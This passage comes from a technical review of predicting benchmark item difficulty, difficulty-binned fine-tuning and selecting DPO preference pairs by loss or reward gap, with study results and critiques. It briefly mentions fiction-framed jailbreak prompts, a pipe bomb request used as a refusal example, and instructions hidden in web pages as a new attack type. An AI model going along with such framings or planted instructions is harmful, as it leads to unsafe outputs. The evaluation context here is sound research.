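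Truong and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 AIR-Bench questions, one with Llama and one with a Mistral-based generator, and collected answers from 35 models. For the eight models not used in calibration, abilities estimated from the original questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from either generated set. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, so this is modest evidence that the new questions measure the same trait as the originals. It doesn't show that the new questions have the requested difficulty. Checking that would require comparing the difficulty requested for each question with the difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

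Some generated questions are also faulty. A chemistry question in the slides lists the correct formula twice, as options B and C. A model that picks the copy not listed in the answer key is marked wrong, so the question may look hard for a reason unrelated to chemistry. Truong and colleagues recommend that human experts review the generated questions.

### Rating what an item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each item by what it requires, which gives a readable reason for a prediction, as an embedding does not. It uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A question about where someone will look for a marble that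 was moved while they were away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people agreed on. Unlike an IRT difficulty, a rating doesn't depend on which models were tested on the item.

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor uses these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate whether the model would pass an item. They compared this approach with a predictor based on simple word embeddings and with a language model fine-tuned to predict the result from the item's text. The table shows the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

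| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The choice of predictor made little difference on familiar tasks. The word embeddings did no better than chance on new benchmarks, while demand ratings kept much of their accuracy. These embeddings were older and simpler than those used by Truong and colleagues, so the comparison may understate how well modern embeddings would perform.

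The advantage of demand ratings was also much smaller for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the ratings predicted GPT-4o's results with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.74 for the fine-tuned model. For the reasoning model o1, the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline for strong models to a shortage of very difficult items, which would be more serious for the models of late 2026.

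The rubrics don't cover a model's willingness to refuse. For example, the bare pipe bomb request and the thriller prompt require similar chemistry, but models refuse them at different rates. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took a step in that direction by having GPT-4.1 assign propensity bounds.

### Explaining difficulty in words

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the features for a rubric. They first fitted a 1PL model to the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 language models on three datasets. They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions and asked what explained the difference. A second model marked which questions matched each explanation, and the researchers kept the explanations that were most useful in a regression on separate questions.

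For GSM8K, one explanation was that the solver must work out a rate or percentage instead of just applying one. Questions that matched it were 2.0 units harder on average. Another explanation, that the reference answer is wrong, applied to only 1% of questions, but they were 3.7 units harder. A maintainer who reads this explanation can repair those questions, whereas an embedding-based predictor would only rate them as difficult.

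The table shows how much of the variance in difficulty each method explained on unseen questions. A value of 0 means the method did no better than predicting the average difficulty every time, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Predictor | GSM8K | Logic tasks from BBH | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal explanations | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
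| Text embeddings from two models | 0.19 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.53 | About 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown ten examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

The explanations predicted difficulty about as well as the best methods that give no reasons, and adding them to RoBERTa raised its GSM8K figure to 0.47. But all the methods leave much unexplained. Predictions from the explanations were typically off by 1.4 units on GSM8K, so a question with a predicted pass rate of 50% could easily have an actual rate of 20% or 80%.

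The results on BBH may be better partly because the methods could tell its tasks apart. In three of the six tasks, the solver must put three, five or seven objects in order, and the top explanation for difficulty was that the solver must order at least five objects. WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, has no such obvious divisions, and every method did poorly on it.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify causes. They used a language model to edit questions by adding or removing one feature at a time, for example by turning a problem about four dogs into one about three. They then ran the edited questions on 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for BBH.

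| Edit | GSM8K accuracy | BBH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to make questions harder | 45% to 30% | 61% to 37% |
| Meant to make questions easier | 26% to 58% | 37% to 65% |

Some of the drop in accuracy after the harder edits could come from changing questions that the models had memorized. Memorization can't explain why the easier edits raised accuracy, so at least some of the explanations probably describe real causes. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the causes may differ for stronger models.

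### When new items or models differ from the old ones

All of these predictors learn which features were associated with failure among the models and items used in training. Suppose most of those models complied with harmful requests framed as fiction. A text-based predictor would learn that a fictional framing makes an item difficult. If developers then trained their models to recognize this trick, the prompts would become easy, but their predicted difficulty would stay the same because their text had not changed. The predictor could also misjudge the difficulty of a new kind of attack, such as a harmful instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads, because nothing like it was in the training data.

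In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) studied the problem of new items on 11 of the datasets that Truong and colleagues used. Their method gives each language model several ability scores and uses a question's embedding to estimate how much the question depends on each ability. They trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 11.

Within a dataset, the method was good at ranking questions by how likely a given model was to pass them. On other datasets, its AUROC for this task was much closer to 0.5. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile across models, so nine in ten models did no better than these figures. Ranking the models on a given question transferred better between datasets, probably because a strong model tends to do well on most questions. That ranking does little to help an evaluator identify which new items are hard.

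A random split of questions can hide this weakness. Many datasets contain questions written from the same template, so a predictor may have trained on near copies of the test questions. Holding out whole datasets or kinds of attack is a better test.

### Checking predictions with a few models

Shang and colleagues warn against using predictions as a substitute for direct testing. An evaluator can still reduce the cost by collecting answers for only some of the new items:

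1. Predict the difficulty of every new item and record the predictions before running any model.
2. Sample items from across the predicted range, with extra items of any new kind.
3. Choose perhaps 20 models from different developers whose abilities are known from older items on the same trait. If the test is confidential, use open-weight models on the evaluator's own computers.
4. Run the models on the sample and compare each item's observed passes with the number predicted.
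5. Add the answers to the old table, and refit both the item difficulties and the predictor.

The comparison between predicted and estimated difficulty should be made separately for each kind of item. A predictor could achieve a high overall correlation by correctly rating fictional prompts as harder than direct ones, yet be unable to rank the fictional prompts among themselves. Even perfect predictions wouldn't correlate perfectly with the estimates, because the difficulty of an item estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of at least 0.45 units.

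When refitting, the evaluator can use the predicted difficulty as a prior, which affects the estimate most for items with few answers. The table shows this for an invented item with a predicted difficulty of 0 and a typical prediction error of 1.4 units, answered by models that all have an ability of 0.

| Answers collected | Difficulty from answers alone | Difficulty with the prediction as a prior |
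|---|---|---|
| None | No estimate | 0 |
| 4 of 5 models pass | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| 17 of 20 models pass | −1.7 | −1.5 |

The evaluator should estimate the typical error from their own sample, since an error measured on an old benchmark may be far too small for new kinds of item. If the predictions are consistently too high for one kind, the evaluator can subtract the average error. If they are unrelated to the results, the evaluator should drop the prior for that kind and collect answers for every item in it.

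## Training on examples sorted by difficulty across thousands of models

Difficulty estimates can guide training as well as testing. Someone who knows how hard each example is can train a model on easy examples, hard ones or a mixture, and check whether what the model learns carries over to other levels of difficulty.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 1,000 small neural networks on each of two language tasks. Training only on examples of about average difficulty gave high accuracy with less than a quarter of the data. Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, estimated a network's ability before each pass through the data and trained it only on examples at or below that level of difficulty. This gave the best accuracy on five of six tasks for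 networks trained from scratch, but on only two of six for BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Psychology-Based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning*, extended the method to newer pretrained models and reported gains.

### Ten bins of rising difficulty

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted a Rasch model to each of six datasets, using the answers of thousands of language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They then sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest).

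| Dataset | Content | Models | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5,870 | 1,319 | 132 |
| MATH | Competition problems, hardest level only | 4,437 | 1,324 | 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 4,359 | 12,032 | 1,203 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 4,433 | 756 | 76 |

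With a complete table of answers, plain pass rates would give nearly the same bins as a Rasch fit. Kordi and colleagues also tried IRT models with more parameters, but these gave odd results. The 4PL put questions that no model had answered correctly in the middle of the difficulty scale. When a question's ceiling, the highest probability of a correct answer, is near zero, the formula predicts failure at every ability level, so the answers no longer determine the question's difficulty.

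The difficulty ranking of the questions was very stable. Fits to random subsets of 25%, 50% or 75% of the models gave rankings that correlated at 0.998 or higher with the full ranking. But even the smallest subsets had more than 1,000 models, and a random subset contains much the same model families as the full set. The result is therefore only weak evidence that rankings would be stable for safety benchmarks with results from fewer than 200 models.

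A check on two Qwen3 models outside the cohort is more informative. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the bins still sorted questions by difficulty for newer models. The check covers only each bin's average accuracy, so individual questions could still be in the wrong bin.

### How far the training carried over

Kordi and colleagues then took seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin, continuing its training on that bin's questions and answers. They tested every copy on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with the original model's.

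Gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, copies of Qwen2.5 14B trained on bin 0 did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but their results worsened quickly from bin 5 upwards. Accuracy could fall below that of the original model if the gap was large enough, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions.

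The pattern varied by benchmark and model family. Performance on ARC barely changed in any bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while the Llama models didn't improve on most of them.

Kordi and colleagues present these results as heatmaps, without giving an average gain for each size of gap or testing for significance, and they used the same random seed for every training run. Small differences on the smaller datasets could easily be noise. Accuracy on a MuSR bin has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for MMLU-Pro. They set aside two other datasets because models showed no meaningful learning from bins of fewer than 55 questions, and MuSR's bins are only slightly larger.

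BBH also combines separate tasks, some much easier than others, so its easiest and hardest bins probably contain different tasks. Training a model on one bin and testing it on the other would then change the task as well as the difficulty. Sorting the questions by difficulty within each task would separate the two effects.

On MATH, the style of the answers could have had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions sampled from Qwen and Llama models. These models probably solved fewer of the hardest problems, which would leave more of the original solutions in the hardest bins. Training on those bins could then look worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

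### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT difficulties with common measures of difficulty, such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak.

| Human measure | Dataset | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
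| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

Longer answers went with harder problems on MATH but with easier questions on MMLU-Pro. Lalor and Yu had found similarly mixed results for sentence length, a common stand-in for difficulty. Its correlation with IRT difficulty ranged from −0.19 to 0.21 across their six tasks.

One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Models may fail a question like this because they lack the knowledge, because the answer key is wrong, or because of how the leaderboard scores answers. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K's hardest bin they found five wrong labels, or just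 under 4%.

### Why other studies disagree

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They tested Llama 2 70B on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

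The result is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help. With examples in the prompt, it was between 72% and 100% in six comparisons on four datasets. The evidence is strongest for ARC, where the estimate was 96%, give or take 10 points, when difficulty was measured by school grade. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, the estimate was 72%, give or take 93 points, so easy examples may not have helped there.

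Four other studies that Kordi and colleagues discuss point in several directions:

- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter model on easier MATH problems. It scored 32.2% on a test of all levels, against 35.4% after training on all levels.
- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, found that models sometimes fail an easier problem after solving a harder one, and that training on hard data makes them more consistent.
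- Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, got the largest gains from the hardest tenth of the examples, using reinforcement learning.
- Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found that models usually did best when training and test questions were similarly difficult.

The studies differ in at least three ways that could affect the result.

| Study | Source of difficulty | Training | Groups compared |
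|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | Failures of thousands of models | Fine-tuning | Ten bins |
| Ding and colleagues | Human results or model failures, depending on the dataset | Fine-tuning | Seven bins |
| Hase and colleagues | Six human measures and one based on models | Examples in the prompt, or light training on 160 examples | Easy and hard |
| Sun and colleagues | Levels set by people | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Levels 1–3 and 4–5 |
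| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of an easier and a harder problem | Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt | Easy and hard |
| Pikus and colleagues | Pass rate of the model in training | Reinforcement learning | Easiest, middle, hardest and random tenths |

Kordi and colleagues mainly blame human difficulty measures and coarse groups. If school grade hardly correlates with difficulty for models, then "easy" and "hard" sets chosen by grade both contain questions that range from easy to hard for models, which would explain why they train a model about equally well. To show how large this effect could be, the table below gives the average gap in model difficulty between an easy and a hard set, in standard deviations, assuming that human and model difficulty both follow a bell curve.

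| Sets chosen by | Easiest and hardest 30% | Easiest and hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Model difficulty itself | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Human measure with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Human measure with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

By this calculation, a weak human measure shrinks the gap far more than wide bins do. But two studies that used both human and model-based measures had the same main finding with either kind, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how well four models of about 7 billion parameters predicted the answers, and training on easy examples still worked nearly as well as training on hard ones. Ding and colleagues still found the best performance near the training difficulty on mathematics competitions and chess puzzles, where the difficulties came from people's results.

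The size of the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions seems to matter. When Hase and colleagues tested models on college science questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the benefit of college ones, eighth-grade examples 74%, and third-grade examples 57%. The third- and eighth-grade examples came from a different dataset, so some of this drop could come from a change in topic, but the drop agrees with what Kordi and colleagues found.

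The training method probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and 56% with eight worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so they must mostly have drawn out skills it already had. Hase and colleagues interpret their results this way too, although they found that trivial examples in the right format didn't work as well. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, which left less skill to draw out. They also updated all the models' parameters over five passes through the data, which gave the training more opportunity to damage other skills.

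The two groups also used different measures. Suppose training on hard questions raises accuracy on new hard questions by 1 point, and training on easy questions raises it by 0.8 points. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovered 80% of the benefit, while a heatmap of gains would show almost no improvement from either. Kordi and colleagues left out each copy's result on the bin it was trained on, because those answers were in its training data, so their results don't show how much training on bin 9 helps with new questions of that difficulty. They could get a rough comparison by using bin 8 as the hard training set and bin 9 as the test.

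### What people can supervise

This dispute matters for alignment because people can label easy examples much more reliably than hard ones. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that physicists who have a doctorate or are studying for one get up to 40% of specialized questions wrong. If training on easy examples carried over to hard ones, developers could supervise models on tasks whose answers people can check and rely on the models to behave well on the rest.

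Easy examples can be the better choice even if correctly labelled hard ones would improve a model more. In one experiment, Hase and colleagues mislabelled hard examples twice as often as easy ones. On the college science questions, training on easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Easy data was also usually better when hard data cost twice as much to collect.

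The relevant difficulty here is difficulty for people, because people have to provide the labels. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models, so their results don't directly show whether supervision generalizes from examples that people can judge to examples that they can't. The weak correlation between human and model difficulty may even help. Annotators can correctly label the question about the rolling ball, which strong models fail, so a set of examples that are easy for people could cover a wide range of difficulty for models.

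Supervision may also carry over better from easy problems to hard ones when a model judges answers than when it writes them. Sun and colleagues trained reward models only on easier MATH problems and used them to choose among solutions to harder ones. The reward models' advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on the harder problems. Using such a reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model was less successful. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of about seven problems out of 262.

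All of these experiments used capability tasks with known answers, and none tested refusals. Annotators can easily agree that a model should refuse a bare request for bomb instructions, but may disagree about a question on drug doses. A developer could train one copy of a model on clear cases and another on borderline cases that experts have labelled carefully, then test both on new borderline cases. The developer should also check that the copy trained on borderline cases still refuses the clear ones, since training on hard BBH questions made models worse at easy ones.

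### Mixed sets and a model's own signals

Kordi and colleagues recommend training on a range of difficulties, but they trained each copy on a single difficulty bin and didn't compare these copies with one trained on a mixed set of the same size. Other studies offer some support for mixing. Ding and colleagues found that on mathematics, randomly chosen sets worked much better than sets of difficult problems.

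Lalor and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger pretrained model. The model classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Examples used | 0.1% of the data | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near average difficulty | 82.4% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| Random | 81.8% | 84.9% | 88.3% |
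| Easiest | 81.6% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| Hardest | 43.7% | 41.6% | 39.9% |

Examples of average difficulty had a small advantage when there was little data, but random examples were best at 10% of the data. The hardest examples were nearly useless, probably in part because many were ambiguous. The selection also did not balance the three possible answers, so some sets may have contained far too many examples of one answer.

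No study here repeated the ten-bin experiment with bins based on a self-uncertainty signal. Pikus and colleagues came closest by using the model's own pass rate, but that requires a grader. Such bins might suit the model in training better, but they would probably differ less in difficulty across models. If a signal correlates with that difficulty at 0.55, about the level Bao and colleagues found for inconsistency, the easiest and hardest tenths would differ in average difficulty by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 3.5. A trainer could compare the two approaches by sorting the same questions both ways, fine-tuning a separate copy of the same model on each bin, and testing all the copies on the same held-out questions.

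## Choosing preference pairs by loss or reward gap

Unlike the examples in the ten-bin experiment, which each had a correct answer to learn, a preference pair records only that one response is better than another. Its difficulty therefore depends on how hard it is to tell which response is better. Researchers estimate this from the loss of a model trained on other pairs, or from the gap between the scores a judge gives the two responses. Most find that easier pairs train a model better, but the reason is harder to establish, since some pairs look difficult only because they are mislabeled.

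### A pair's loss as its difficulty

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Each pair has a margin, m, and a loss:

m = β [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]

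loss = −log σ(m)

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. The constant β controls how far the trained model may move from the reference.

Before training, the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 80. With β = 0.01, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If the changes favoured the rejected response by the same amount, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.31. A loss above 0.69 therefore means that training has moved the model towards the rejected response.

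The quantity σ(m) resembles the chance of passing an item in IRT. But m comes from a single model and doesn't separate the model's ability from the pair's difficulty.

A model can memorize the label of any pair it trains on, so a low loss on that pair doesn't show that it was easy. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, avoided this problem by measuring loss only on pairs outside the training set:

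1. Split the dataset randomly in half and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Calculate each model's loss on the half it didn't train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

They call the result validation loss. To check that it reflects something stable, they trained four models on ten random subsets each and tracked 300 other pairs through all 40 runs. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs, and for each model, the correlation between this order and validation loss was 0.92 to 0.93.

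### What the hardest pairs do to training

Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k is smaller and has cleaner labels. Training on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60% of Argilla worked better than training on the full dataset. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models.

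The order of the pairs mattered little, since the easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted. The researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other runs, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the results.

Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. On Argilla, the best share of the data to train on was about 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, and they cover only one model family. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), which measured the difficulty of prompts instead, offers some support. Easier prompts generally gave better DPO results, but the difference almost disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The study attributes this to the model's greater capacity.

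Difficulty rankings also carried over between model sizes, but imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by the 3-billion-parameter model, it improved somewhat less than with its own ranking.

Selective DPO drops the pairs with the highest validation loss and trains on the rest from easy to hard. The table shows its AlpacaEval 2 results after training on half of UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

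| Model | Win rate | DPO | Selective DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Raw | 12.5% | 28.9% | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Raw | 15.5% | 25.3% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adjusted for length | 18.2% | 24.9% | 6.7 |

The abstract of *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports a "9–16%" improvement in raw win rate, which the lay summary correctly gives in percentage points. The gain is smaller after adjusting for response length, because Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, which judges often favour.

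The comparison may overstate the gain for two reasons. The DPO scores come from another group's earlier paper, so the training settings differed. Gao and colleagues also chose the 50% cutoff using experiments on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently reran Selective DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Selective DPO raised Llama 3 8B's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. On Mistral 7B, the raw rate rose a little and the adjusted rate fell. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Selective DPO scored 3% after adjustment, against 20% for DPO, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test. The rerun suggests that much of the raw gain comes from longer answers.

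Dropping hard pairs can also weaken some of a model's skills. Mistral 7B scored 30% on GSM8K after ordinary DPO and 14% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to removing mathematical pairs and partly to the model giving correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 29%.

The selection method also takes about three and a half times as much training as one ordinary run, because it requires six runs on half the data, followed by a final run on half.

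### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A wrongly labelled pair would also have a high validation loss, because a model that learned from mostly correct labels would prefer the other response. The consistent learning order doesn't rule out mislabelling, since models would learn a wrong label late in every run.

Gao and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla pairs and training Mistral 7B on the result. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause.

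The test rules out only that most of these labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that 30% but make the other 70% wrong. The researchers also ran the test on Argilla, although UltraFeedback has more known errors and showed a larger drop.

On UltraFeedback, reversing only the labels that a reward model identified as wrong raised the raw win rate by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. This suggests that obvious labeling errors explain little of the harm, if the reward model found most of them. Reversing a label also can't fix a pair whose two responses are equally good or equally bad.

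The paper's examples show that some labels are wrong. In one of the three Argilla pairs with the highest loss, the task is to punctuate a short line about a ferry trip. The response labelled as better adds the punctuation and then a long description of the route, while the rejected response just punctuates the line. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses are full of giggling and baby talk. Another of the hardest pairs has the opposite pattern, with a gushing answer about World Cup tickets labelled as better than a plain "Yes". Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult examples as likely to be mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex.

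The results for larger models are better evidence that some hard pairs are sound. There is no obvious reason why wrong labels would help a larger model, so the pairs between the 64% and 81% cutoffs probably include useful ones that the smallest model couldn't learn from. But larger models may also just tolerate errors better. To find out, researchers could have people relabel a random sample of hard pairs without seeing the original labels, then check whether training on the hard pairs with confirmed labels still does harm.

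### Difficulty with an oracle

The reward gap has a similar problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, the chance that an annotator picks the better response is σ(gap). Annotators would mislabel 45% of pairs with a gap of 0.2, 27% with a gap of 1, and only 5% with a gap of 3. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports that training worked better on pairs with larger gaps, and gives as one reason that an occasional grading mistake is less likely to reverse their order.

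Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that earlier studies disagree, some favouring large gaps and others small ones. To separate difficulty from confounding factors, they assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They then know every gap exactly, and a pair labelled by the oracle can be hard without being mislabelled.

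In one comparison, easier pairs consistently gave better results than hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. This held especially with smaller base models, and even when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, while using a fifth of the compute.

This is stronger evidence than the label-reversal test that wrong labels aren't the only problem with hard pairs. It doesn't show how much harm wrong labels do in real datasets, where no oracle is available. The GRPO result doesn't directly contradict Pikus and colleagues, who got the largest gains from the hardest prompts, because a hard prompt can still have a large gap between a correct solution and a wrong one.

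The oracle result also doesn't fully explain the harm that Gao and colleagues found, because reward gap and validation loss often identify different pairs as hard. Gao and colleagues divided their pairs into three levels of validation loss and found that reward gaps overlapped heavily between levels, whether calculated from a reward model's scores or from GPT-4's ratings. For example, a response with a subtle error in a long calculation may score far below a correct one, yet a small model may fail to tell them apart. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, likewise reports that external reward gaps and a model's own margins can give contradictory assessments of the same data.

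Several other studies support choosing pairs with large gaps. Lin et al. found that such pairs trained better reward models, and extended the result to DPO, in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. *Less is More* (2025) combines gaps from external reward models with the model's own margins to reduce the effect of noise in any one of them, then selects pairs with large combined gaps.

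### Why sound pairs might still do harm

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues suggest that it is more common when the responses are similar, and that DPO therefore makes poor use of such pairs.

Their alternative trains the model on large-gap pairs with DPO, then trains it to reproduce the preferred response in small-gap pairs. With about 7,400 UltraFeedback pairs in the second stage, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO alone. The two-stage method also did better than dropping the small-gap pairs. But when the researchers moved about 30,000 pairs to the second stage, the win rate fell to 3.8%, so the cutoff matters.

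*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) also found that the effect depends on the training method. On a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, DPO scored higher with 20,000 easy pairs than with all 80,000 (1.907 against 1.859). PPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best with the full set. PPO used only the prompts from these pairs at this stage, so similar responses or wrong labels couldn't affect its training in the same way.

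### Evidence for hard and intermediate pairs

The clearest disagreement is in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), which ranks pairs by the DPO margin of a model that has already had preference training and keeps the 10% with the smallest margins. For any one model, a smaller margin means a higher loss, so these are the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues drop.

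They argue that DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−m), times a constant. The weight is 0.05 for a margin of 3 and 0.5 for a margin of 0, so hard pairs change the model more. But a larger change isn't necessarily an improvement. The argument also assumes that margins aren't negative, while their ranking puts the most negative margins first. In those pairs, the selection model scores the rejected response higher, so the label may be wrong.

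The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO.

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

Choosing pairs with small margins beat random selection on all four datasets, but only by about one point each time, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts. Random selection came close to the full dataset or beat it, so training on fewer pairs works mostly because the data is redundant.

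The comparison with Selective DPO is weak. Gao and colleagues designed the method to keep about half the data and found that keeping too little also hurt performance. Qi and colleagues describe it as using reward-model uncertainty, which the original doesn't use, so they may have tested a different method.

Their results for reward models are more relevant to safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, reward models trained on the hardest 10% of pairs were 1.4 to 4.3 points more accurate than those trained on all the data. On the reasoning part, they were less accurate for every dataset, by up to 22 points. Hard pairs may therefore contain useful information about borderline requests, although some of RewardBench's own safety labels wrongly favour refusal. Anyone who discards hard pairs should check safety separately from general win rates.

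Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated each preference pair's influence, or how much a training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They found that pairs with intermediate influence worked best. In tests on two small models, low-influence pairs made the models worse at ranking new pairs, while high-influence pairs led to overfitting.

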